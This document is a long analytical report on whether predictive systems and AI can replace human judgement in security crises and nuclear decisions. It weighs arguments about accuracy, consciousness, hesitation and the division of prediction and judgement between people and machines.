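# Human and machine judgement in security crises: can predictive systems replace the person who decides?

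## What is claimed about people and machines in a security crisis

Armed forces and intelligence agencies rely on predictive systems to help detect missile launches, sift intelligence and pick targets. A predictive system is any formula, model or AI that outputs a prediction, from a simple scoring rule to a language model (an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text). Many officials and scholars hold that when a state believes an attack may be under way, a person has to decide what to do, because human vision and consciousness contribute something that no predictive system can replace.

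In May 2026, Saif Al Dhaheri, who directs the National Operations Center at the United Arab Emirates' emergency authority, made a version of this claim at a panel on AI in crisis management. The panel was held by Rabdan Academy, a security and defence college in Abu Dhabi. Al Dhaheri said that technology supported response teams, "but people make the call", according to Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026). He said the teams often had just 90 seconds to act on missile and drone threats, and had to watch several systems at once and miss nothing.

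Al Dhaheri was content for AI to handle routine disruptions such as power cuts. He wanted command rooms to automate low-level responses and keep human judgement for cases with grave consequences. Even in those cases, a person with 90 seconds to decide cannot check the raw sensor data, so most of what they know about the threat has come from a machine.

### Three claims that often run together

"People make the call" can stand for three different claims, and the speakers at Rabdan moved between them.

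The accuracy claim is that people predict or decide better than machines, at least in a crisis. Anyone with enough cases and a record of what turned out to be true can test it. Oleksandr Balanutsa, Ukraine's ambassador to the UAE and a former deputy defence minister, relied on this claim when he warned that with the wrong metrics, everything can look fine on the screen while you head in the wrong direction. The panel also heard the opposite case from Ben Kite, a retired major general and former director of UK Defence Intelligence. He argued that crises usually go wrong because people misread the information they have, rather than because they lack it, and that their biases get stronger under pressure. He also suggested that AI could monitor the decision-makers for fatigue and overload.

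The capacity claim is that a decision requires something machines lack, such as consciousness or a sense of what is at stake. The panel agreed that ethical judgement remains uniquely human. One speaker described operators who had to delay an interception because there were civilians below. This example combines two kinds of question. The first is whether people are under the flight path, a question of fact that a machine with good population data might answer faster than an operator. The second is how much danger to those people is worth accepting to stop a missile, which is presumably what Balanutsa had in mind in saying "Only a human can make that call." Test scores alone won't settle the capacity claim, because someone who holds it can grant that a machine always gives the right answer and still deny that it has decided anything.

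Another claim, the authority claim, is that a person ought to decide, however accurate the system is. Balanutsa put this in terms of responsibility, which stays with whoever presses the button even if the system recommended the wrong decision. Someone can accept this claim and still believe that machines predict better than people, and even that they weigh consequences better.

Evidence bears on the three claims very unevenly. If a machine beats expert forecasters over several hundred questions, that casts doubt on the accuracy claim but does not affect the authority claim. Likewise, a good moral reason for leaving a person in charge is no evidence that the person will do the job well.

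Scholars mix these claims about as freely as officials do. In Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Endeavor in Counterterrorism* (2026), the terrorism scholar Rohan Gunaratna and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski call human intelligence the "irreplaceable core" of the field. Their reasons concern accuracy (experienced analysts correct errors that AI systems make), capacity (running an informant takes trust and empathy) and authority (AI cannot bear responsibility for a decision). Most of *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), by Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, is about what machines can and cannot predict. Brenner also writes that the more consequential a decision is, the less people will want machines alone to make it, which is a claim about what people will accept.

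### What sets a security crisis apart

Political scientists have a standard definition of a foreign policy crisis, which is close to a security crisis. According to Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. The project studies military-security crises since the end of the First World War. One of its aims, according to the ICB Project's *Project Info*, is to test how the stress of a crisis affects how leaders cope and choose.

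Because that definition depends on what leaders "perceive", a false alarm creates a real crisis if they believe it. Software now influences what they believe. The University of Birmingham's *Crisis computing and the edge of uncertainty* argues that, in crisis systems generally, algorithms that classify and rank events set the threshold for what deserves attention. On this view, a machine that only sorts alerts has already influenced the decision.

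In this report, a security crisis is a situation in which a state must decide quickly, with poor information, how to handle a threat, and a mistake could have violent and irreversible consequences. This definition is somewhat wider than that of a foreign policy crisis. It covers an air-defence operator who sees an unknown object on the screen as well as a president who receives a launch warning. Such decisions differ in several ways from routine ones, like approving a loan or routing a parcel, where predictive systems have had their clearest successes.

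Security crises leave little time to decide, which is usually an argument for machines because they are fast. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists fabricated outputs and misclassifications among the weaknesses of military AI, but adds that stress and organisational pressure also make human decisions less reliable, especially on compressed timelines. People are therefore least able to check the machine's output when it most needs checking.

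Security crises have few precedents, and Brenner uses the Cuban missile crisis to warn about systems that learn only from historical data. For 38 days the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. The warning is fair, but the analysts who made this mistake were people, and it is not obvious that human experience is a better guide to unprecedented events.

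The adversary in a security crisis deceives and adapts. Rain doesn't respond to people carrying umbrellas, as Brenner says, but governments watch one another and adjust. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a savvy opponent will change the problem or poison the data from which the AI learns. Terrorist groups already do something similar when they switch to coded language and new platforms to escape detection. A system's past accuracy is therefore a weaker guide than usual to its future performance, because the opponent has a reason to make the next case unlike the earlier ones.

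The goals in a security crisis are disputed, whereas a lender knows roughly what a bad loan is. Ministers may want to protect a city, spare civilians, keep an ally's support and avoid escalation (raising the level of threat or violence), and they may rank these goals differently. Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that objectives and limits in war depend on political preferences and moral values, and that strained alliances or bad relations between civilian and military leaders make it harder to agree on them.

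Finally, the decision cannot be reversed. A model that is right 95% of the time is excellent for loan decisions, because the gains from the many good loans cover the losses from the few bad ones. In a security crisis, the harm from one launch on a false warning could outweigh the benefit of every earlier correct decision. Average accuracy is therefore less useful to a government than to a bank, whether people or machines make the decisions.

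Crises differ in how much of this they involve. A country under repeated drone attack collects many similar cases and quickly learns which guesses were wrong. Operators of nuclear early-warning systems have had no real attack to learn from.

### What the terms mean

Goldfarb and Lindsay use a definition of prediction from economics, "the process of filling in missing information" from the data available. The missing information can concern the present as well as the future, so identifying an object on a radar screen as a missile or an airliner is a prediction. They define judgement as the specification of payoffs, which means deciding what matters and how much, so that a prediction can lead to a choice.

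Two commanders can have the same prediction and still decide differently, because they differ in their judgement of how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a system puts the chance that an object is a missile rather than an airliner at 30%. If a commander thinks that shooting down an airliner and letting a missile through are equally bad, firing makes sense only above 50%, so he holds fire. If another commander thinks that letting a missile through is ten times worse, the threshold drops to 1 in 11, about 9%, and he fires.

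Most people use "judgement" more loosely than economists do. Kite blames crisis failures on flawed human judgement, but he describes people misreading information, which the economists' definition would mostly class as bad prediction. The looser usage makes it easy to infer from "people must judge", which may be true, that "people must interpret the evidence", which needs a separate argument.

Two more terms describe how well a person and a machine do together. Augmentation means that the person does better with the machine than alone. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either does alone. Suppose an officer classifying alarms as real or false is right 70% of the time alone and 75% of the time with advice from a machine that is right 80% of the time. This is augmentation without complementarity, because the officer improves by five percentage points but the state would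 do better still by using the machine's answers alone. To be less accurate than the machine, the officer must have overruled it wrongly more often than rightly.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes real results of both kinds from a single experimental design. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%, which is the same pattern as in the invented case. When classifying images of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. This second result is complementarity, which the paper calls "synergy".

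Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the formal version. If L is the average error on a given set of cases, complementarity holds when

L(team) < min{L(person), L(machine)}.

They attach some cautions that matter more in a crisis than in a clinic. One can compute L only after learning the right answers, so a decision-maker cannot use it at the time to choose whom to believe. L is also relative, so a poor analyst and a poor machine can achieve complementarity and still perform badly together. It measures only accuracy, while institutions also care about things like legality and accountability.

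The argument that a person should stay in the decision because people add accuracy requires complementarity, since otherwise the machine alone would do as well or better. Augmentation is enough if the argument rests on authority, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept it as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Much of the research tests only for augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 came with a measurement of the AI working alone. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of person or AI alone.

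### Ways of sharing a decision

In the most familiar arrangement, the machine advises and a person decides. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. People then decide how to respond. Researchers also mostly study this arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's input. In one version, called a human in the loop, the machine's recommendation takes effect only if a person approves it. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that nearly everyone wants this for nuclear weapons, and in 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch them.

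Alternatively, the machine handles easy cases and passes hard ones to a person, as in Al Dhaheri's command rooms. Somebody has to define in advance what counts as hard, and a serious case that resembles a routine one may never reach a person.

A person can also hold a veto, so that the machine's choice takes effect unless someone stops it in time. This differs from approval when nobody answers, which matters if there are only 90 seconds to respond. An interceptor that needs approval would stay on the ground, while one subject to a veto would launch. The safer default depends on whether a wrong launch or a failure to launch would be worse, and the designers have to settle that beforehand. Many would choose a veto for defending a city against an incoming missile, but hardly anyone would for a nuclear launch.

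Finally, the machine may act alone. According to The News International's *AI warfare*, AI is already part of missile defences and of weapons that set their own targets. The report also cites scholars who warn that people may approve an opaque system's proposals without fully understanding them. If they approve everything, having a human in the loop differs little from letting the machine act alone.

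Official rules aren't always clear about what a person must decide. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official could take this to mean that a person must approve every shot, or only that a commander must decide to switch the system on.

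### The three positions

Brenner, Gunaratna, Kruglanski and most of the Rabdan speakers hold, with different emphases, that predictive systems cannot replace the human mind when a state must decide under threat. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, would have machines predict and people judge, and they expect cheaper prediction to make human judgement more valuable. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College see no reason to think people have any inherent advantage that sufficiently advanced machines could not match or surpass.

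## The case that human vision and consciousness cannot be replaced

People who think that no predictive system can replace the person in charge usually give one of four reasons. Some say that only people can imagine an event with no precedent. Others point to the skill in judging situations that commanders develop over a career. A third group holds that deciding about war requires a conscious being with something to lose. A fourth argues that human doubt and delay have stopped crises from turning into wars.

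Parts of the case are out of date. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2016 article for crisis managers, McCabe wrote that "nurture, narrative, vision and environment" shape human decisions, and doubted that software could predict how a refugee crowd in the Congo would react to a food drop. He also complained that algorithms failed to handle spelling mistakes and local groups' different names for the same place. Language models now handle both fairly well. Anyone who argues that machines will never replace human vision has to identify a limitation that the next generation of machines won't overcome.

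### Imagining what has never happened

Brenner discusses the limits of AI forecasting briefly in *Myth of the AI Oracle* and at greater length in an academic article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026). He accepts that AI will help with strategic planning and improve short-term political forecasts, but he denies that it will end strategic surprise, in which an adversary's major move catches a government unprepared.

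Predictive systems are limited partly by their data. Information on North Korea remains difficult to collect, the law puts some data off limits, and classification rules keep agencies from pooling what they have. Adversaries plant false information, and AI now mass-produces it. Developers short of real data can generate synthetic data, meaning artificial records with the same statistical properties as real ones, but Brenner points out that these only mimic the past.

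Human analysts, like machines, can't read a North Korean document that nobody has obtained, and a good forgery fools them too. Secrecy may even limit people more, since a government could clear one system to read files that it would never show to any single analyst.

Brenner's point about history is stronger. A model learns by reducing its error on past cases, so we have good reason to expect it to be accurate on new cases only if they arise in the same way. In nuclear strategy, new cases may arise differently. Analysts worked for four decades with two rivals, Washington and Moscow, and the Irregular Warfare Center considers that framework obsolete now that China is rapidly expanding its arsenal. A model trained on Cold War deterrence would have no example of a three-sided nuclear crisis. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) goes further, arguing that AI cannot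 reliably even complement people in understanding the strategic environment.

However, no president or general has lived through a three-sided nuclear crisis either. The argument favours people only if they can take an unprecedented event seriously in some way that machines cannot, and Brenner's own examples make this harder to believe. Besides the CIA's mistake about Cuba in 1962, he cites two other surprises. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner also cites President Trump's recent certainty that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

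Brenner uses these cases to show that AI can't open a closed mind, and he is right that a warning doesn't help a leader who ignores it. But machines didn't cause the people in these cases to close their minds, so the cases are some evidence against leaving the decision to people.

A machine would probably have changed nothing in 1962, because a system trained on Soviet behaviour would have made the same inference as the analysts. In 1941, a program running thousands of scenarios would not have skipped one for sounding absurd unless an officer had set it to. In 1973, Israel had the evidence but gave it too little weight. A model trained on Israeli intelligence reports might well have absorbed the same assumption about Egypt, even though weighing evidence is prediction, which machines are supposed to be good at.

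The evidence from 1973 looks ample partly because of hindsight. Gary Saul Morson and Julio Ottino, in a passage quoted on the blog ayjay (2026), warn that AI can make this worse because, given enough data, it produces accounts of the past in which the outcome seems inevitable and the warning signs obvious. If a model "predicts" the 1973 war from the archives, that is therefore little evidence that it would have done so at the time.

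Brenner's examples leave out the best evidence for human vision. In August 1962 John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. He had no precedent to go on. The Soviets were installing air-defence batteries there, so he put himself in Moscow's position and asked what the batteries were for. He thought they must be meant to guard something valuable. His analysts disagreed, and their view became the official estimate. McCone was right, but in September nobody had a sure way to tell whether to trust him or the analysts.

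A machine could plausibly help with this kind of thinking. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will matter most to nuclear strategy by helping people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. For example, it could suggest motives that a minister's staff have not considered. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, which models competition between businesses, leaves it to people to decide when to change the frame instead of optimising within it. But in that model, managers who are making good money rationally choose not to change anything.

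Brenner's deeper claim is that no amount of data would be enough, because the future is contingent, meaning that the same present can lead to several different futures. He borrows from meteorology, where tiny errors of measurement grow until the forecast is worthless. In a simple chaotic system an initial error ε grows roughly as ε·e^(λt), so a forecast stays useful until about

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/ε),

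where λ is the rate of growth and Δ is the largest error that users can tolerate. Better measurement always buys more time in such a system, although each tenfold improvement adds only the same fixed amount. Palmer (2024), a climate physicist, describes a harsher limit. For the equations that govern fluids, it seems that no forecast can reach beyond a fixed horizon, however small the initial error.

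If politics can only be predicted up to a point, that limit applies to people as well as machines. Being conscious doesn't let a president foresee next year's coup. The research group AI Impacts uses the word "headroom" for the gap between human ability and the best possible ability. If there is little headroom in political forecasting, machines will never be much better at it than people, but that is no reason to expect them to be worse.

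Governments, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. If a state mobilises because its analysts predict an attack, the attacker may call it off, and the prediction will look wrong. Brenner connects this with a paradox named after Michael Handel, a scholar of military surprise, which ends with the words "the greater the risk, the smaller it becomes." A daring attack seems so unlikely that the defender doesn't prepare for it, which makes the attack less risky.

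Suppose an attack fails 80% of the time against an alert defender and 20% of the time against an unprepared one, and the attacker will go ahead if the risk of failure is below 50%. A defender who concludes that nobody would take an 80% risk stands down, so the attacker faces a risk of only 20% and attacks. If the defender foresees this and stays alert, no attack comes and the alert looks like a waste of money. Any confident forecast therefore turns out wrong once the defender acts on it. But the defender can deter the attack without a forecast by being on alert more than half of the time, at moments the attacker can't guess, because this keeps the risk of failure above 50%.

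Brenner seems right that developers can train AI to consider Handel's paradox but that AI cannot make it disappear. Still, a machine could avoid roughly the mistake that the officers of 1941 made, because it could keep to a random schedule of alerts even when the threat sounded far-fetched.

Brenner argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to mean AI capable of human thought and emotion but more powerful than any brain, could be surprised. It would have quirks, biases and a point of view, and he holds that anything with a point of view can be surprised. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognition in a decade or less and to disrupt strategic thought completely. Brenner's argument does little to counter this view, because it shows only that a superior machine would still make mistakes. A government choosing between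 a person and a machine needs to know which would make fewer mistakes, and as machines improve, that could be the machine.

Brenner's other worry about AGI, that it would be wonderfully persuasive, is harder to answer. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the more creative an AI's strategy is, the less well people can understand it. A leader would then struggle to tell a brilliant plan from a mistaken one. A persuasive machine could defend both equally well, and this problem gets worse as machines improve.

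### The commander's trained eye

Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, used the term *coup d'œil* ("stroke of the eye") for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation at once. He called it "the rapid discovery of a truth" that an ordinary mind would miss or reach only after long reflection. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes it as the instinct a commander near the front uses to adjust tactics as events unfold, and compares it to T. E. Lawrence's "flash of the kingfisher across the pool".

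Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, want to protect this ability. By "judgement" they mean both how a commander reads a situation and what the commander values, a broader sense than economists use. They worry that AI may take away the practice through which officers acquire *coup d'œil*. Their argument doesn't require commanders to read situations better than machines, and they treat as secondary the question of whether machines give better recommendations in particular contexts. They describe three ways in which officers could lose this practice.

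Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, reports a similar result from researchers at the Wharton School. When an AI assistant was wrong, users followed it about three-quarters of the time, and they felt more confident in their answers. A 30-second time limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow a faulty AI. An officer who accepts the machine's answer in this way never commits to their own reading of the situation, and so never learns whether it would have been right.

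Another risk is algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same or similar models and so shares the same blind spots. If five officers each have a 20% chance of missing an enemy deception, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead follow the same model, which misses only 10% of deceptions, each officer becomes more accurate, but the chance that all five miss the deception rises to 1 in 10. Brenner similarly warns that agreement among a government's AI systems would make surprise more likely. In practice, officers also share blind spots without AI, as those who dismissed an attack on Pearl Harbor did. They attend the same academies and read the same doctrine, so their mistakes are far from independent.

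Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use the term "delegated infopolitik" for cases where designers build political and ethical choices into a system and commanders can't see that anyone made a choice. War on the Rocks (2026) describes an example called the "triage trap". Aircraft have minutes of fuel left, an AI highlights a single building, and the discussion narrows to that building. This differs from automation bias because the commander never sees any alternatives to weigh against the machine's suggestion.

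The figures on automation bias measure how often people deferred to a machine at the time, so they do not show whether *coup d'œil* decays. Showing that would require following similar officers for years, some with AI and some without. Automation bias could also decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI, as Horowitz (2026) expects. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat largely assume that *coup d'œil* deserves protecting. Hill and Gerras, who have a low opinion of intuition, would dispute that.

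Clausewitz was also describing generals who fought many battles and saw the results. An air-defence officer under nightly drone attack gets that kind of practice, but a president facing a launch warning has had none. In the most dangerous crises, then, AI may have little trained perception to erode.

Better machines would make the erosion of skill worse, because the more accurate a system becomes, the more sensible it is to follow it, and the fewer chances officers get to work things out for themselves. This loss matters less if the machine is nearly always right. The remaining argument is for keeping people in practice in case an enemy jams or fools the system, much as airline pilots still learn to fly by hand.

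Officers' judgement depends in large part on their training. Defense.info's *Who Really Commands?* discusses the work of Murielle Delaporte, who warns that officers will lose initiative if their training rewards them for following the machine. She also wants AI to play the enemy in exercises and respond to each decision an officer makes, which could give officers more practice than they get now. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to require written reasons for officers' decisions, appoint colleagues to challenge those reasons, and keep a way of working without computers.

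### Having something to lose

Some people object to a machine deciding even if it sees everything a commander sees. An opinion piece in Stars and Stripes (2025) credits Kennedy's restraint with averting nuclear war in 1962 and argues that AI could not have done the same because it lacks emotions, empathy and a sense of responsibility. Ramirez writes that AI "knows neither fear nor taboo". In his view, a leader may reject a nuclear strike as unthinkable, whereas an optimising system rejects it only if the strike scores badly against the system's objectives.

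Philosophers and computer scientists made this case well before anyone proposed using language models in war. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote one of the first chatbots, distinguished deciding from choosing. He argued that a computer can decide by calculating an answer from rules, but that choosing takes judgement, which comes from living a human life among other people. He concluded that computers should not be given some tasks, even if they could do them.

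*Mind over Machine* (1986), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, argues that learners begin by following rules and, after long experience, simply see what to do. Hubert Dreyfus thought that people get past competence only if they care how things turn out, because the pain of failure and the satisfaction of success teach them what matters in a situation. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith called what computers do "reckoning". He reserved "judgement" for thought that is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting in it, which is a much wider sense than the economists'. On this view, a computer can process a radar track, but it doesn't care whether the track is an aircraft with people on board.

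Together these ideas support the argument that deciding well about war requires understanding what is at stake, and that only a being for whom things can be at stake understands this fully. On this view, predictive systems can't decide well about war, however accurate they are, because they have nothing at stake. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay republished by Reader Supported News, illustrates the point about understanding by saying that an AI may not understand what Reagan and Gorbachev meant when they said that nobody could win a nuclear war.

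The usual reply is that only the decision matters. If a machine holds back whenever a wise and frightened person would, the people under the missiles are just as safe. Restraint also does not require fear. Ramirez is right that a system that simply maximises expected value will use a nuclear weapon whenever the expected gains exceed the expected losses. But designers can build in the equivalent of a taboo, without the feeling, by forbidding the use of nuclear weapons outright, so that the system picks the best of the remaining options whatever the result of the calculation.

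Modern systems weaken Dreyfus's version of the argument in particular. He was mainly attacking software that followed hand-written rules, but today's models learn from examples, and every error during training changes the model. This learning doesn't seem to depend on whether the model feels bad about the error.

Smith's defenders can reasonably reply that a ban covers only what the designers thought of. Someone who cares about the people on the aircraft will look again when the radar track seems odd, even if no rule requires it, and will go on caring in a situation that nobody foresaw. Tests can show that a machine behaves like a careful person in the cases tested, but a security crisis is likely to differ from those cases. The same problem applies to people. Voters can't test how a president will behave in a nuclear crisis, and have to infer it from how the candidate has behaved elsewhere.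 People do have an advantage, because we know roughly what they want and fear, and we know much less about why an AI system behaves as it does.

Feelings are also unreliable guides to what is at stake. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify the blind spots of human decision-makers. Slovic is known for his research on one of them, psychic numbing, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and can even shrink. If felt concern were the qualification for deciding about nuclear war, people would be poorly qualified, because their concern does not keep up with the harm when the harm is largest.

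Feelings other than concern can push people towards war. Jon Lindsay, quoted by Georgia Tech, attributes the true horrors of battlefield AI less to misaligned machines than to the "Homeric judgment of the warriors who wield them". A leader who fears nuclear war may hold back, but one who fears losing their missiles on the ground has a reason to launch first. Having something to lose does not guarantee restraint either, because a ruler who expects to die if the war ends badly may gamble on a bigger war.

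The argument from consciousness claims that machines will make worse decisions than people, and that a machine decides nothing because nothing matters to it. Better machines could in principle refute the first claim by behaving well over a long record of difficult cases, though for nuclear decisions, fortunately, no such record is likely to exist. More accurate predictions would not refute the second claim. A conscious machine would, but nobody has an agreed test for one. It would also be open to Brenner's objection, because a machine with human emotions might have the biases that come with them. Even someone who is sure that machines will never be conscious needs a further reason to think that their decisions will be worse.

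### Restraint through hesitation

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, thinks that human weaknesses are useful. His article "Salvific User Error" appeared in 2026 in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and the Russian-language outlet RTVI has published long extracts. "Salvific" means bringing salvation, and the title refers to departures from procedure that prevented a war, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to treat a missile warning as false.

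Orlando starts from the classical deterrence theory of Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, in which deterrence works only if leaders have time, can communicate and can reassess the situation. The time available has been shrinking. An intercontinental missile arrives in less than 30 minutes, missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan arrive sooner, and Orlando thinks hypersonic weapons could leave leaders only three minutes. This has led some experts to propose an AI version of the Dead Hand, a system that retaliates automatically if an attack disables the chain of command. Orlando objects that the doubt, fear and caution people bring to the decision keep deterrence stable. He would let AI analyse data and make systems more reliable, but not launch missiles.

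He supports this partly with dated evidence about what AI cannot do. He cites ChatGPT-4's failure to explain its own thinking and the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. AI systems can now solve many of those puzzles. The argument is better without these examples, because the value of waiting does not depend on how capable the machine is.

It depends on what waiting costs. Take a leader who would retaliate against a real attack, and let p be the chance that the attack is real, r the chance that waiting exposes a false alarm, H the harm of a mistaken launch and D the harm of delaying a justified one. Waiting is better if

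(1 − p) · r · H > p · D.

With p at 50%, r at 20%, H at 100 and D at 5, the left side is 10 and the right side is 2.5, so the leader should wait. If the country's missiles would be destroyed on the ground, D might be 50, which raises the right side to 25 and makes waiting look like a mistake.

D is low for a state with a secure second strike, because it could absorb an attack and still retaliate, for example from submarines. Horowitz thinks such states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. Under the inequality, a possible reason is that they lose little by leaving time for a human decision. Secure second-strike forces may therefore contribute as much to restraint as human doubt does.

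Hesitation can also be a mistake. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973 thought Egypt would not risk attacking. Both men disbelieved a warning because it didn't fit their idea of how a sensible enemy would behave. Petrov was right, but Egypt did attack. Orlando's argument is strongest for nuclear launches, because a mistaken launch can be much worse than a delayed one.

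In other fields, delay is becoming more dangerous. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that a human review step can be a structural disadvantage against an opponent who has none. It cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

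A threat deters better if the enemy is sure that it will be carried out, and a human being who may hesitate makes it less sure. War on the Rocks quotes Dr. Strangelove, the scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film, on the doomsday machine, which is "completely credible and convincing" because no human can meddle with it. But that also means nobody can intervene after a false alarm. Orlando expects that some states may automate their arsenals whatever others do, and that enemies who suspect this will be less likely to attack. He compares this to the "madman theory", on which a leader gains by seeming reckless. He still concludes that automation would expose everyone to catastrophe without making any nuclear power safer.

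Human caution can also fail when leaders most need it. In work summarised by Texas National Security Review, Rose McDermott explains that common biases can undermine deterrence, especially under time pressure, when people may fall back on fast, intuitive thinking. A contributor to the same journal's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that AI could give leaders longer to decide by spotting signs of an attack sooner, but adds that more people expect AI errors to make crises less stable.

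A designer can also make a machine hesitate by requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm an attack, or a fixed delay before any launch. Panic will not cut the machine's wait short. Petrov's kind of hesitation is harder to build in, because he went against his instructions, and a machine that did this would normally count as defective. An officer's readiness to disobey is valuable when the instructions are bad, but it is dangerous when they are good, so a government may not want to depend on it. It can instead write the delay into its procedures for both people and machines, provided that its forces can survive the wait.

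## The case for letting machines predict and people judge

One proposal is for machines to estimate how likely an attack is and for people to choose the response. The reasoning is that a person may be worse than a machine at reading a crisis and still be the right one to decide what to do, because the decision also depends on what people want and what they are prepared to lose. Psychologists and engineers have divided work between people and machines in similar ways since the 1950s, and have had to redraw the boundary as machines improved.

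### Earlier ways of dividing the work

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed 11 abilities. Fitts and his co-authors thought people were better than the machines of the day at six: detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at the other five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

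Engineers used the Fitts list for decades. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) defends it as a rough but sound theory of automation, in which engineers automate whatever the machine does better. Fitts's group had warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and machines have since matched people in several of the six abilities the list assigned to humans. The case for dividing the work now rests mostly on judgement, the last item on the human side.

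Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two of the critics de Winter and Dodou discuss, reject such lists for treating human strengths as fixed. When a machine takes over a task, the person's job changes. A radar operator who used to track aircraft by hand now watches a machine do it, and people watching for rare faults get bored and miss them.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a closer partnership, in which computers would do the preparatory work while people set goals, formed hypotheses and judged the results. Licklider, a psychologist who became a computing pioneer, had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. People would also handle very unlikely situations, which he thought were too numerous to neglect. If 100 different emergencies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance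 of happening this year, the chance of at least one is nearly 1 in 10.

Licklider was already considering how computers could be used in war. He argued that a battle would be over before a commander could spend a day with a programmer, wait until the following week for the computer to run the program and then read a 20-foot printout. But he expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

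In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a designer could automate: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation, from 1 to 10. At level 1, the person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 10, it decides and acts without the person. An air-defence system could therefore analyse radar data with very little human involvement but only recommend whether to fire.

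### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgement

In a 2022 article in *International Security*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay applied a similar division to war. They argue that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. For an air-defence officer, the data are radar returns, and the prediction is the probability that an object is a missile. Judgement means deciding how bad it would be to shoot down an airliner or let a missile through, and the action is to fire or hold.

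Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When a good gets cheaper, people usually want more of its complements, which are the goods they use with it. A fall in the price of bread, for example, increases the demand for butter. (Complementarity between a person and a machine is a different idea, which concerns how accurate they are together.) An army with thousands of new predictions a day needs good data to produce them, and people to decide which predictions are worth having and what to do about them.

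Goldfarb and Lindsay also appeal to military history. Industrial machines took over much of the moving and firing, and digital systems later took over much of the work of collecting and sending information. Each time, people had more to do in the rest of the decision. Smaller forces with guided weapons, for example, needed larger and better-educated headquarters to choose the targets. But people could move to the rest of the decision because machines couldn't yet do it. If machines now take over prediction and then learn to judge as well, people will have no further step to move to, so the earlier pattern is weak evidence about what happens next.

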